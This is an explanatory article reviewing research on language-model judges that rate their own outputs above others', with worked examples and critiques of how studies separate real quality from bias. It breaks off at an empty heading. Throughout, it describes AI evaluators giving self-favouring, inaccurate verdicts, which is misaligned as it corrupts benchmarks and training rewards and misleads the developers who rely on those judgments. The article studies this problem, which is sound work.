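# Evidence that language-model evaluators rate their own outputs above others'

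## What a language-model judge does, and why it might pick its own answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers use these models to write answers and, increasingly, to grade them. A model prompted to grade or compare outputs is called a judge (or an evaluator, or "LLM-as-a-judge"), and the model that wrote the outputs is called the generator. The same model can do both, and since 2023 many studies have reported that models in this position favour their own outputs. Researchers disagree about how much of this preference is undeserved and what causes it.

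Researchers began using language models as judges because human graders were in short supply. People who read and rate outputs are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which compare an output's wording with that of a reference answer, work badly for open questions with many good replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) established the use of language models as judges with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups for which language models graded the answers. Norman and two co-authors (2026) call this the dominant way of evaluating language models.

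Judges mark the outputs in many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Their verdicts are also used to rank models on leaderboards. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models on tasks from 44 occupations by comparing two submissions at a time, with the models' names hidden. In training, a judge's verdicts can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rated outputs more likely. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes such a set-up. Some developers train a separate reward model, which learns to score answers from examples of preferred ones. A prompted judge takes its criteria from the prompt instead, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains, so the same model can mark very different tasks. A biased judge probably does more damage in training than in testing, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

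AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a good example of practice in late 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, judges mark each submission against pass-or-fail checks and compare it with another model's submission on depth of analysis and on presentation. The results are used to calculate an Elo rating, the system used in chess to rate players according to whom they beat. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview handle the checks, and three other models from the same developers handle the comparisons. The firm uses panels of three to reduce bias towards submissions from the judge's own model or family, but a single judge from the panel decides each verdict. GPT-5.5 is also one of the models being tested (its score at a medium setting is set to 1000 on the Elo scale), so roughly a third of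 the checks on its work should fall to GPT-5.5 itself. Other benchmarks on the same site have only one judge. In HealthBench, which OpenAI created, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks all the replies.

People who build these systems know about self-preference. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the known concerns about judges, and so does guidance from Google reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

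### One question, two answers

For example, two models might give decent answers to the question "Why do we have leap years?" The model that will later act as judge gives the orbit answer: "The Earth needs about 365¼ days to go round the sun, so every fourth year gets an extra day." Its rival gives the seasons answer: "A year is slightly longer than 365 days. Without leap days the calendar would slip against the seasons by about 24 days a century."

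In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the question and two answers, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues published a prompt that instructs the judge to give a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed form that a script can read. It also instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, though the judge may not comply. The prompt omits who wrote each answer, and the judge does not remember writing its own answer because each request starts afresh.

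With single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, from 1 to 10 in the same authors' prompt. Comparing two answers therefore takes two requests, and if both get an 8, the scores don't show which is better. Scores and comparisons can also conflict. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not choose the higher-scored answer when it sees them side by side. Evaluators accept these problems partly because scoring many models takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Fifty models need fifty sets of scores, but they form 1,225 pairs.

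Rubric grading splits the verdict into yes-or-no questions about one answer. A rubric for the leap-year question might ask whether the answer gives the length of the year as about 365¼ days, explains what would happen without leap days, and mentions that most century years are not leap years. The orbit answer gives only the length and the seasons answer only the consequences, so each scores one point. The judge still has some discretion. A lenient judge might accept the seasons answer's "slightly longer than 365 days" as giving the length of the year, and that answer would then win by two points to one.

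Any of these formats can include a reference answer, such as a worked solution to a maths problem, for the judge to mark against.

### Reading a preference from the vote

Before a language model writes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When a judge is about to write its verdict, the probabilities of "A" and "B" show how strongly it favors one answer over the other, which the verdict alone does not.

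Suppose the orbit answer stands first, as A. The judge gives "A" a probability of 0.68 and "B" 0.12, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over tokens that are not votes. Dividing 0.68 by the sum of the two votes, 0.80, gives a preference of 0.85 for the orbit answer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, normalise the votes in this way. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the preference as

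s(x, A, B) = P(vote = A | x, A, B),

where x is the question and the vertical bar means "given".

When the seasons answer comes first instead, the judge's preference for the orbit answer, now B, is 0.45. The texts are the same, but the judge picked whichever answer came first both times. This is position bias, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as favouring a response for its order rather than its quality. It is a problem for every use of judges, and in a study of self-preference, a researcher who always put the judge's own answer first would count position bias as self-preference.

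Researchers therefore run each comparison in both orders and average the results, which in the example gives (0.85 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.65. If first place adds a fixed bonus, here 0.20, the orbit answer gains it in one order and loses it in the other, so the bonus cancels. Real position bias may not be this regular. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first with near certainty, the average will be close to 0.5 and carry almost no information about the answers. Studies that have only the written verdicts can do something similar. Zheng and colleagues, for example, count a win only if the answer wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. Swapping the order does not correct length bias, the tendency of a judge to favour longer answers regardless of quality.

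The same method works for single scores. Panickssery and colleagues have the judge rate a text from 1 to 5, then average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of using the number it writes. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5 produces a score of 4.2.

### Self-preference and self-preference bias

Averaging the judge's preference for its own answer across many questions measures how much it favours itself over a given rival. Self-preference is a judge's observed tendency to rate its own outputs higher than others', whatever the reason. "Own" means only that the same underlying model wrote the text. Panickssery and colleagues state explicitly that they use "self" in this empirical sense and do not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

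Self-preference bias is narrower: it is the part of self-preference that the quality of the outputs does not justify. Measuring it takes some verdict to treat as correct, known as a gold label. The gold label can come from human graders, from an automatic check (the code passes its tests, the number matches) or from a panel of other models. With gold labels in hand, Roytburg and colleagues compute the bias by subtraction:

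bias = average preference for the judge's own answer − share of pairs in which the gold label favours that answer.

A bias estimate is only as reliable as its gold labels. Human graders disagree with one another, and a panel of models may have its own biases.

Some papers use "self-preference" for any tendency of a judge to favour its own outputs, while others use it only when humans rate the texts as equally good. Two papers that report self-preference may therefore have measured different things.

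### Four reasons to vote for one's own answer

Sometimes the judge's own answer is better. A strong model should win nearly every comparison with a weak one, and a competent judge should pick it even when the strong model is the judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a test that only asks a model whether its own text beats another's cannot separate the model's performance from its preference for itself.

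A judge can also pick its own answer by mistake on hard questions, without favouring itself. Roytburg and colleagues argue that the pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse come disproportionately from questions the model handles badly, and that a model that cannot solve a question may also be poor at judging answers to it. If the judge guesses, its own answer wins half of these pairs, which looks like favouritism because it wins none under the gold labels.

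A judge may also pick its own answer because the answer matches its taste or beliefs. Training gives a model a manner of writing, such as a one-line answer followed by bullet points, and as a judge it may reward that manner in any answer. Similarly, a model that has wrongly learned that every fourth year is a leap year will write that, and as a judge it may mark down a rival for correctly writing that 1900 was not a leap year. This error is consistent rather than random, but it isn't favour towards an author, since a different model with the same mistaken belief would get the same benefit.

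Most people who hear that a judge prefers itself probably imagine that it votes for a text because it wrote that text. To do this, the judge needs some cue about who the author is. The prompt might name the author, or the judge might be capable of self-recognition, the ability to tell its own text from text by others. Self-recognition alone would not show that the judge votes based on authorship. As Panickssery and colleagues note, a model can prefer its own texts without recognising them, and in principle it could also recognise them and still vote on quality.

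### What a ten-point excess leaves open

Imagine a judge that compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own in 70. Human graders, who supply the gold labels, prefer the judge's answer in 60 pairs and the rival's in the other 40. The subtraction gives a bias of 10 points. (Let the hundred pairs stand for many thousands, so that chance in the choice of questions plays no part.)

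The excess of ten is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many undeserved wins the judge gave itself. The judge might have chosen its own answer in all 60 pairs where it deserved to win and in 10 of the 40 where it did not, or in 55 of the 60 and 15 of the 40. A judge that ignored quality and chose its own answer 70% of the time would have the same excess, with 42 deserved wins and 28 undeserved ones. Many researchers therefore look at the two groups of pairs separately. They call self-preference harmful when the judge favours its own answer against the gold label, and legitimate when the gold label agrees.

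Even with the simplest split, 60 deserved wins and 10 undeserved ones, the scores don't show what caused the undeserved wins. The judge may have understood 20 of the 40 lost pairs and correctly voted for the rival, then guessed at random on the other 20 and picked itself in ten. It may instead have made no random errors, but in ten pairs its own answer had bullet points, which it rewards and the human graders do not. Or it may have recognised its own text in those ten pairs and voted for it for that reason. In all three cases the judge gives itself 70 wins and the human graders give it 60, so collecting more pairs would measure the ten-point gap more precisely but not explain it.

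Researchers can test these explanations by changing the answers or their labels and checking whether the judge's votes change. If the judge is choosing at random, it will pick another model's equally poor answer just as often as its own. If it favours a particular style or an answer that shares its mistaken belief, it should also favour another model's answer with that style or belief. If it responds to authorship, it should stop favouring its own answer once neither the wording nor the labels reveal the author, although rewording a text to hide its author can also remove the style that the judge prefers.

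## The first reports, 2023 and 2024

The early studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures are out of date. Their designs are still worth knowing because later researchers reused them or tried to fix them.

### Win rates on MT-Bench

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference as one of several possible faults in language-model judges. They called it self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology. Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, LLaMA-13B, and its derivatives Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. The first three also acted as judges. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from the same six models. Zheng and colleagues then calculated how often each model beat the other five, excluding ties, first from each judge's votes and then from the human votes.

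GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The model judges also favoured some models other than themselves, which suggests that part of the gap arose because the judges and humans preferred different kinds of answers. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the data were too limited and the differences too small to determine whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled test would be hard to build because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality too.

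They were right to be cautious, because the data were limited. Six models form 15 pairs, so 80 two-turn questions give 2,400 comparisons. The human graders cast about 3,000 votes, little more than one per comparison, and two graders who both named a winner agreed only about 81% of the time. The figure for Claude-v1 rests on even less data. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders only 23.8% of the time, against 65.0% for GPT-4. Inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, so many of Claude-v1's votes were left out of the win rates.

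A strong model can also get a higher win rate from itself than from people without favouring itself, if it judges more accurately than they do. Suppose GPT-4 deserves to win 90 comparisons out of 100. Human graders who get 15% of comparisons wrong at random will give it 78 wins, because their errors turn more wins into losses than losses into wins. A judge that gets only 5% wrong will give it 86, eight more than the humans. This may have happened with GPT-4, which agreed with human graders more often (85%) than they agreed with one another. It's unlikely to explain all of Claude-v1's 25%.

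At least two later papers treat the result as stronger evidence of self-preference than Zheng and colleagues did. Panickssery and colleagues list it among the first works to recognise that language models tend to prefer their own text. Fadnis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *INSPECTORRAGET*, used the MT-Bench votes that Zheng and colleagues had released to demonstrate an IBM tool for inspecting evaluation results. They found that GPT-4 "seems to prefer responses from its own model" and advised telling stakeholders about this "slight bias". They gave no figure for the bias, and their finding isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same votes.

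### Scoring summaries by their probability

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, ran a much larger comparison, but with a different kind of evaluator. Their 20 evaluators did not read a prompt and write a verdict. Each one calculated how probable a summary was, given some other text:

score = Σ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎, S).

Here hₜ is the summary's t-th token, h₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎ are the tokens before it, and S is the other text. The weights wₜ are normally equal. A summary scores well if the model assigns its wording high probability, which is called low perplexity.

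The models came from six families (BART, T5, FLAN-T5, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Cohere) and varied in size and in how much extra training on summaries they had received. They summarised 500 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, and then scored one another's summaries against either the article itself or a reference summary written by a person. Liu and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give their highest scores to summaries from their own underlying model. The effect was stronger when the evaluator had only the article for comparison, and stronger still when evaluator and generator matched in size and extra training.

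When the score is based only on the article, this result is almost guaranteed. A model writes a summary by choosing tokens that it considers probable given the article, and the score measures how probable the same model considers those tokens given the same article. The effect was weaker when the score used a reference summary, probably because the generator never saw that summary. The bias is a real problem for anyone who uses these scores to compare summaries, as people did, especially to check factual accuracy. But the result doesn't show that a judge that reads two answers and writes "A" or "B" will behave in the same way.

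The published scores also do not show how large the bias was, because Liu and colleagues rescaled each evaluator's scores so that the generator it scored highest received 1 and the one it scored lowest received 0. An evaluator with raw averages of −1.0, −1.5 and −3.0 for three generators ends up with 1, 0.75 and 0, and so does an evaluator with averages of −1.00, −1.05 and −1.20, which barely differ.

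Shared training seems to have mattered as well as shared identity. T5 evaluators with extra training on XSUM preferred summaries by BART models trained on XSUM to those by T5 models without that training, even when the articles came from CNN/DailyMail. Some evaluators also gave higher scores to longer summaries. The generators differed greatly in ability too, which makes it hard to separate self-preference from quality, as Panickssery and colleagues objected.

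### GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as judges of news summaries

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues returned to prompted judges, using three models that they considered closer in ability: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They took 1,000 articles, with their human-written summaries, from each of the same two news collections. They mainly wanted to find out whether self-recognition causes self-preference, and later trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further to test this. The results here are from before that training.

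The design removed some obvious differences between the summaries. Each model had to write one sentence of no more than 30 words for XSUM, and three or four lines of fewer than 20 words each for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers also standardised punctuation and initial capitals to match the human summaries. The judge then saw the article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and had to answer "1" or "2" to show which it preferred. The prompt did not reveal who wrote them. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the summaries.

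| Judge | Articles | Average preference for own summary | Chose own in both orders | Chose the other in both orders | Changed its choice with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.705 | 59.3% | 18.0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 87.7% | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.582 | 30.2% | 12.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.431 | 15.1% | 33.2% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 0.511 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 75.5% |
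| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 100% |

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that all three models disproportionately favour their own summaries. These averages, which combine the two rival models and the human writers, show this clearly only for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 leaned towards its own summaries on XSUM and away from them on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 had almost no preference on average, and on CNN/DailyMail its choice depended on the order of the summaries in almost every case, so its votes there provide almost no information about the summaries themselves. The preferences were also much weaker when the judges scored one summary at a time. Panickssery and colleagues also note a different result on another task, question answering, where Koo and colleagues (2023) found less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

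Even GPT-4's score of 0.912 could be deserved, because GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models and may have written the best summaries. Nobody had rated these summaries for quality, so the researchers could not subtract the part of the preference that was justified.

### When two preferences add up to more than one

Panickssery and colleagues argued that they could show self-preference without human labels. If two models each compare their own summaries with the other's and agree about quality, their preference scores for their own summaries must add up to 1. For example, if one model gives its own summaries 0.7, the other should give its own 0.3. The researchers found a sum greater than 1 for every pair of models.

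The argument can be made exact. Let g be the first judge's average preference for its own summaries and l the second judge's average preference for its own. Let q be the share of pairs in which a gold label would favour the first model. The first judge's bias is then g − q, and the second's is l − (1 − q). Adding them gives

(g − q) + (l − (1 − q)) = g + l − 1.

The unknown q cancels out, so the two biases add up to the excess over 1, whatever human graders would have said about the summaries. If the excess is positive, it shows without any human grading that at least one judge rates its own work higher than the gold labels would justify.

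But it doesn't show which judge is wrong. If a strong model gives its own summaries 0.80 and a weak model gives its own 0.35, the excess is 0.15, and the same votes fit different biases depending on how often the strong model's summaries really are better. If they are better in 80% of pairs, the strong judge has no bias and the weak one overrates itself by 0.15. If they are better in 65%, the strong judge overrates itself by 0.15 and the weak one has no bias. If they are better in 90%, the strong judge underrates itself by 0.10 and the weak one overrates itself by 0.25.

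A bigger problem is that a sum above 1 doesn't require any favouritism. Suppose the strong model wrote the better summary in 80% of pairs and judges every pair correctly, so it gives itself 0.80. The weak model can't tell good summaries from bad ones and picks at random, so it gives itself 0.50. The sum is 1.30. If the strong model guessed and the weak one judged correctly, the sum would be 0.70. Models that write worse summaries are probably also worse at judging them, so we should expect sums above 1 even if no judge favours its own summaries.

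Llama 2 looks much like the guessing judge in this example. On CNN/DailyMail, its average of 0.505 and GPT-4's 0.912 add up to 1.417, though both averages cover several opponents, so this is only a rough substitute for the sum from their direct comparison. The sum could be that far above 1 if GPT-4 judged well and Llama 2 voted by position, or if GPT-4 badly overrated itself. Differences in taste could also push the sum above 1 if each judge rewards its own style.

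Panickssery and colleagues also concluded from the sums that both models prefer themselves on at least part of the dataset. This doesn't follow, because the researchers added average probabilities, and such a sum can exceed 1 even when the judges agree on every pair. If the strong judge gives its own summary 0.80 in every pair and the weak judge gives its own 0.35, the sum is 1.15, yet both prefer the strong model's summary every time and differ only in how confident they are. The conclusion would be correct if the researchers had counted votes. If one judge picked itself in 80 pairs out of 100 and the other picked itself in 35, both must have done so in at least 15 of the same pairs, where they can't both be right.

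The argument also doesn't apply to comparisons with human-written summaries, because their writers did not vote. This is a serious gap, since all three models showed their strongest self-preference against the human summaries. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for undeserved self-preference was indirect and that a proper test would have to control for quality. Roytburg and colleagues later criticized early tests in general on the same grounds.

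### GPT-4-Turbo's ranking of GPT and Claude models

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) checked for self-bias by comparing GPT-4-Turbo's ranking of models with the human ranking for difficult questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo's ranking came from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that Li and colleagues selected from the site. GPT-4-Turbo, the benchmark's default judge, compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 version, with each pair presented in both orders.

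Of five GPT models, three stood one place higher with GPT-4-Turbo as judge than with human voters, and two did not move, an average rise of 0.6 places. Of four Claude models, Claude 3 Opus kept its place, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 2.1 each fell by one, and Claude 2.0 fell by two. That is an average fall of 1.0. (The authors give 0.8, apparently because they divided by five instead of four.)

These shifts are in the direction expected from self-preference, but they are tiny. They are also not independent, because when a GPT model and a Claude model swap neighbouring places, the swap counts as both a rise and a fall. Some neighbours were probably too close to rank reliably. The benchmark could separate 87.4% of pairs among its 20 models with confidence, which leaves about 24 of the 190 pairs undecided. But a bias can also exist without changing the ranks, since a judge may add several points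 to a model's win rate without moving it past the next model, and a model that is already first can't rise.

The check also tests family bias, undue favour towards models from the judge's own developer, more than it tests self-preference, because the judge was the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo and the GPT-4-Turbo among the 20 ranked models was the April 2024 version. Even without family bias, the GPT models would have gained places if they wrote in a style that this judge rewards more than human voters do. In another experiment on the same benchmark, Li and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, and its score from GPT-4-Turbo rose from 44.5 to 53.5. The advantage disappeared when they adjusted the scores for length and formatting.

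Li and colleagues proposed reducing the bias by combining the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With both judges, the GPT models fell by 0.4 places on average and the Claude models rose by 0.5. Li and colleagues took these more balanced averages as a sign of less self-bias. The combined ranking of all 20 models was closer to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 96.5% against 93.2% for GPT-4-Turbo alone. But it was no closer for the nine GPT and Claude models, whose individual shifts add up to eight places with both judges and seven with GPT-4-Turbo alone. The averages are small partly because Claude 2.1's rise of three places offsets a fall elsewhere.

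## Using human labels to separate quality from bias

If people have voted on the same pairs as the judge, researchers can check each of its verdicts against the human votes, in addition to comparing rankings and win rates.

### Equal opportunity applied to judges

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, based their measure on equal opportunity, a criterion for fairness in automated decisions that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. It requires a program to recognise deserving cases equally often in every group. For example, a bank's loan program meets the criterion if, among people who would repay, it approves the same share of men and women. When a language model is the judge, the two groups are its own answers and other models' answers, and a deserving answer is one that a human preferred.

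The bias is the difference between the two groups:

Bias = P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

The two answers in a pair are numbered 0 and 1. Y is the number of the answer the human preferred, Y′ the one the judge preferred, and S the one the judge wrote. The first probability is how often the judge agrees with people who preferred its own answer, and the second is how often it agrees with people who preferred the rival's. The score is 0 if the judge agrees equally often with both groups, 1 if it always picks its own answer, and −1 if it always picks the rival's. The formula leaves out pairs whose answers people found equally good, where favouritism might be easiest to see. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2025 study of résumés, uses the same measure with human raters.

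Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' answers and a visitor's vote. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six small open models (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b), all of which already had answers in the collection. The researchers gave the judges Zheng and colleagues' prompt, averaged each judge's vote probabilities over both orders of the answers, and discarded replies that did not follow the required format.

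For GPT-4, this left 2,238 pairs in which one of the answers was its own and the voter had named a winner.

| Human vote | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer | Total | GPT-4 agreed with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 | 0.945 |
| For the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 | 0.425 |

The gap is 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, the largest of the eight. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B have the next largest gaps. Three judges, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, have negative gaps, which Wataoka and colleagues interpret as the judges' tendency to underrate their own answers.

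In one of the 160 pairs where GPT-4 preferred its own answer and a human voter preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's, the user had asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-3.5-Turbo listed some. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user, then listed some too. Wataoka and colleagues found that disagreements like this were often about style, or about a model's policy on what to mention first, rather than about factual errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the voter, but that also meant choosing its own answer, so this pair is consistent both with each model favouring itself and with the two models having different tastes.

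The same table can make GPT-4 look almost unbiased. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), and the voters chose it in 1,960 (87.6%). Roytburg and colleagues define bias as the difference between these shares, which is only 2.3 percentage points. The difference is small because the 160 pairs in which GPT-4 chose its own answer against the vote are mostly canceled by the 108 in which it rejected it against the vote. In the equal-opportunity measure, the 108 are a small fraction of the 1,960 pairs in which the voters chose GPT-4's answer, while the 160 are more than half of the 278 in which they did not.

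### A gap of 0.62 from a judge with no bias

The group of 278 is small because GPT-4 usually beat its rivals in 2023. Its small size matters a great deal if voters sometimes make mistakes, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a strong model's answers are compared with weaker models' answers in 1,000 pairs, and the strong model's answer is truly better in 970. Voters identify the better answer 90% of the time. The strong model then judges the same pairs and is also right 90% of the time. Its judgments don't depend on which model wrote each answer, and its errors are independent of the voters' errors.

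| Human vote | Pairs | Judge's answer truly better | Rival's answer truly better | Judge agrees with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the judge's answer | 876 | 873 | 3 | 786 (0.90) |
| For the rival's answer | 124 | 97 | 27 | 34 (0.27) |

The gap is 0.62, larger than GPT-4's, even though the judge has no bias. Most of the second row consists of voters' mistakes, since the judge's own answer was better in 97 of those 124 pairs. A judge that is usually right will therefore usually disagree with the vote in these pairs, and every such disagreement looks like favouritism. The judge's answer is so rarely worse that even a modest error rate among voters produces more false defeats than real ones.

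In the example, as in GPT-4's results, the voters favour the judge's answer in 87.6% of pairs. If that share stays fixed and the judge is right 90% of the time, the gap depends only on how accurate the voters are. It is 0 if they never make mistakes, 0.29 if they are right 95% of the time, and 0.62 if they are right 90% of the time. Nobody knows how accurate the Chatbot Arena voters were, but Zheng and colleagues' graders agreed with one another 81% of the time, as one would expect if each were right about 89% of the time and their errors were random. This is only a rough guide, because the graders worked on different questions from the voters and some of their disagreements must have been about taste.

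A judge without any bias could plausibly score as high as 0.520, so that score can't be taken as the size of GPT-4's bias. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was unbiased. People and models probably make some of the same mistakes, such as trusting a confident but wrong answer, and shared mistakes would make the gap smaller than in the example.

Evenly matched models would avoid the problem. If the judge's answer were better in 500 of the 1,000 pairs, the same voters and judge would agree in 410 of 500 pairs on each side, and the gap would be 0.

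For a weak model, the error has the opposite sign. Suppose its answer is better in only 200 of 1,000 pairs, the voters are still right 90% of the time, and the model, also a poor judge, is right 60% of the time. It agrees with the voters in 140 of the 260 pairs where they preferred its answer and in 440 of the 740 where they preferred the rival's. The gap is −0.06, even though the model is unbiased. The three judges with negative values were among the weaker models of early 2023, so they may not have been biased against their own answers.

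Wataoka and colleagues also calculated a version of the measure that ignores the human votes: how often a judge picks its own answer minus how often it picks the rival's. GPT-4 again came first, with 0.749, and Vicuna-13B again came second, with 0.382. The researchers say these figures cannot show unfairness because they do not account for quality, but note that the order closely matches their main result. The match could also mean that the main result still partly reflects which models write the best answers.

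More accurate votes would not fully separate quality from bias. A strong model's losses are probably narrow, whereas many of its wins are clear. Any judge makes more mistakes when two answers are close, so it will agree less often with voters who preferred the rival's answer, whether or not the judge wrote one of them.

### Running other judges on the same pairs

Checking how unrelated judges vote on the same pairs addresses the problem directly. If they also favour the strong model more than people do, that part of the excess does not come from a model judging its own outputs.

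In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with somewhat newer models. Annotators at the data-labelling company Toloka compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models then judged the same pairs. The researchers calculated how much more each judge favoured a model's responses than the annotators did, then subtracted the corresponding figure for six control judges from other developers.

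Two of the twelve judges evaluated responses from exactly the same model as themselves. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points more than expected from the judgements of the annotators and control judges. Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own, with a difference of −3.2 points. The 95% confidence intervals, 8.4 to 11.5 and −5.6 to −1.1 respectively, both exclude zero.

The subtraction works best when the control judges are about as accurate as the judge being tested. In the example above, a blind judge that is right 95% of the time would give the strong model 92.3% of the wins, 4.7 points more than the voters do. Subtracting the results of controls that are also right 95% of the time would cancel this excess. Controls that are right 90% of the time would show no excess, so all 4.7 points would look like bias. Two of the six controls in PRIMEAPE, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini,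 failed to give a readable verdict more than a quarter of the time, so they were probably poor controls for a good judge.

Length may explain much of GPT-4o-mini's result. Its self-preference figure comes from the six languages other than English, and it wrote the longest responses on average in all six. As a judge, it chose the longer response 11.3 points more often than people did, the largest difference among the twelve judges. In English, an older GPT-4 wrote the shortest responses on average, and GPT-4o-mini disfavoured them by 7.0 points. A judge that rewards length and ignores authorship would show the same pattern. Comparison with the control judges would remove this effect only if they favoured long responses equally, but their average excess over people was under 3 points.

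### A regression on scores from nine judges

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used single scores instead of votes. They wanted to avoid mistaking either better answers or leniency for bias. Leniency is a problem for anyone who only compares a judge's scores for its own answers with human scores, since a generous judge gives everyone high marks. The solution was to fit a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors adds to a score, to all the judges' scores at once:

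judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ·S + γⱼ·own + λ·family + η + ε

S is the human score for the answer. The term δⱼ is how lenient judge j is overall, and βⱼ is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the extra score judge j gives its own answers when people rated the answers equally. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote the answer, and λ is the extra score for those answers, estimated for each family. The remaining terms are a common starting value (α), an adjustment (η) for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness, and the variation the formula doesn't explain (ε).

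In one of the paper's simulated examples, the judge multiplies the human score by βⱼ = 0.8 and adds a bonus of γⱼ = 0.25 to its own answers. The other terms are zero on average. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer an average of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Without the human scores, the bonus would be hard to see in a judge that writes poor answers, because it would only make up for their low quality, and it would look too large in a judge that writes good answers.

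The human score S is the mean of three people's ratings. Roytburg and colleagues later wrote that Spiliopoulou and colleagues control for quality with "third-party judge labels", which in this field could easily mean labels from other models. The phrase probably comes from the abstract of the Spiliopoulou paper, which refers to "an independent, third-party judge (e.g., humans)". Spiliopoulou and colleagues did use scores from other models, but only to check their main result. For that check, they took one model family at a time, used its judges' average scores to measure the quality of other families' answers, and excluded the family's own answers and judgments. Roytburg and colleagues also group Wataoka and colleagues with studies of questions that have a checkable answer, although Wataoka and colleagues' labels were visitors' votes on open-ended conversations.

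#### The data

The researchers, who worked at Amazon Web Services, chose 596 prompts from six public collections, including MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used. They left out potentially harmful requests and very subjective ones, such as a request for a joke. Nine models answered every prompt and served as judges: Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. The answers and judgments date from November 2024, so the models tested are now about two years old.

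Trained raters scored all 5,364 answers on completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The models used the same scales. To catch careless raters, the researchers mixed in deliberately spoiled answers, such as ones with the word order of each sentence reversed or ones written for a different prompt. They removed raters who repeatedly gave these answers high scores and had other people redo their work.

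#### The estimates

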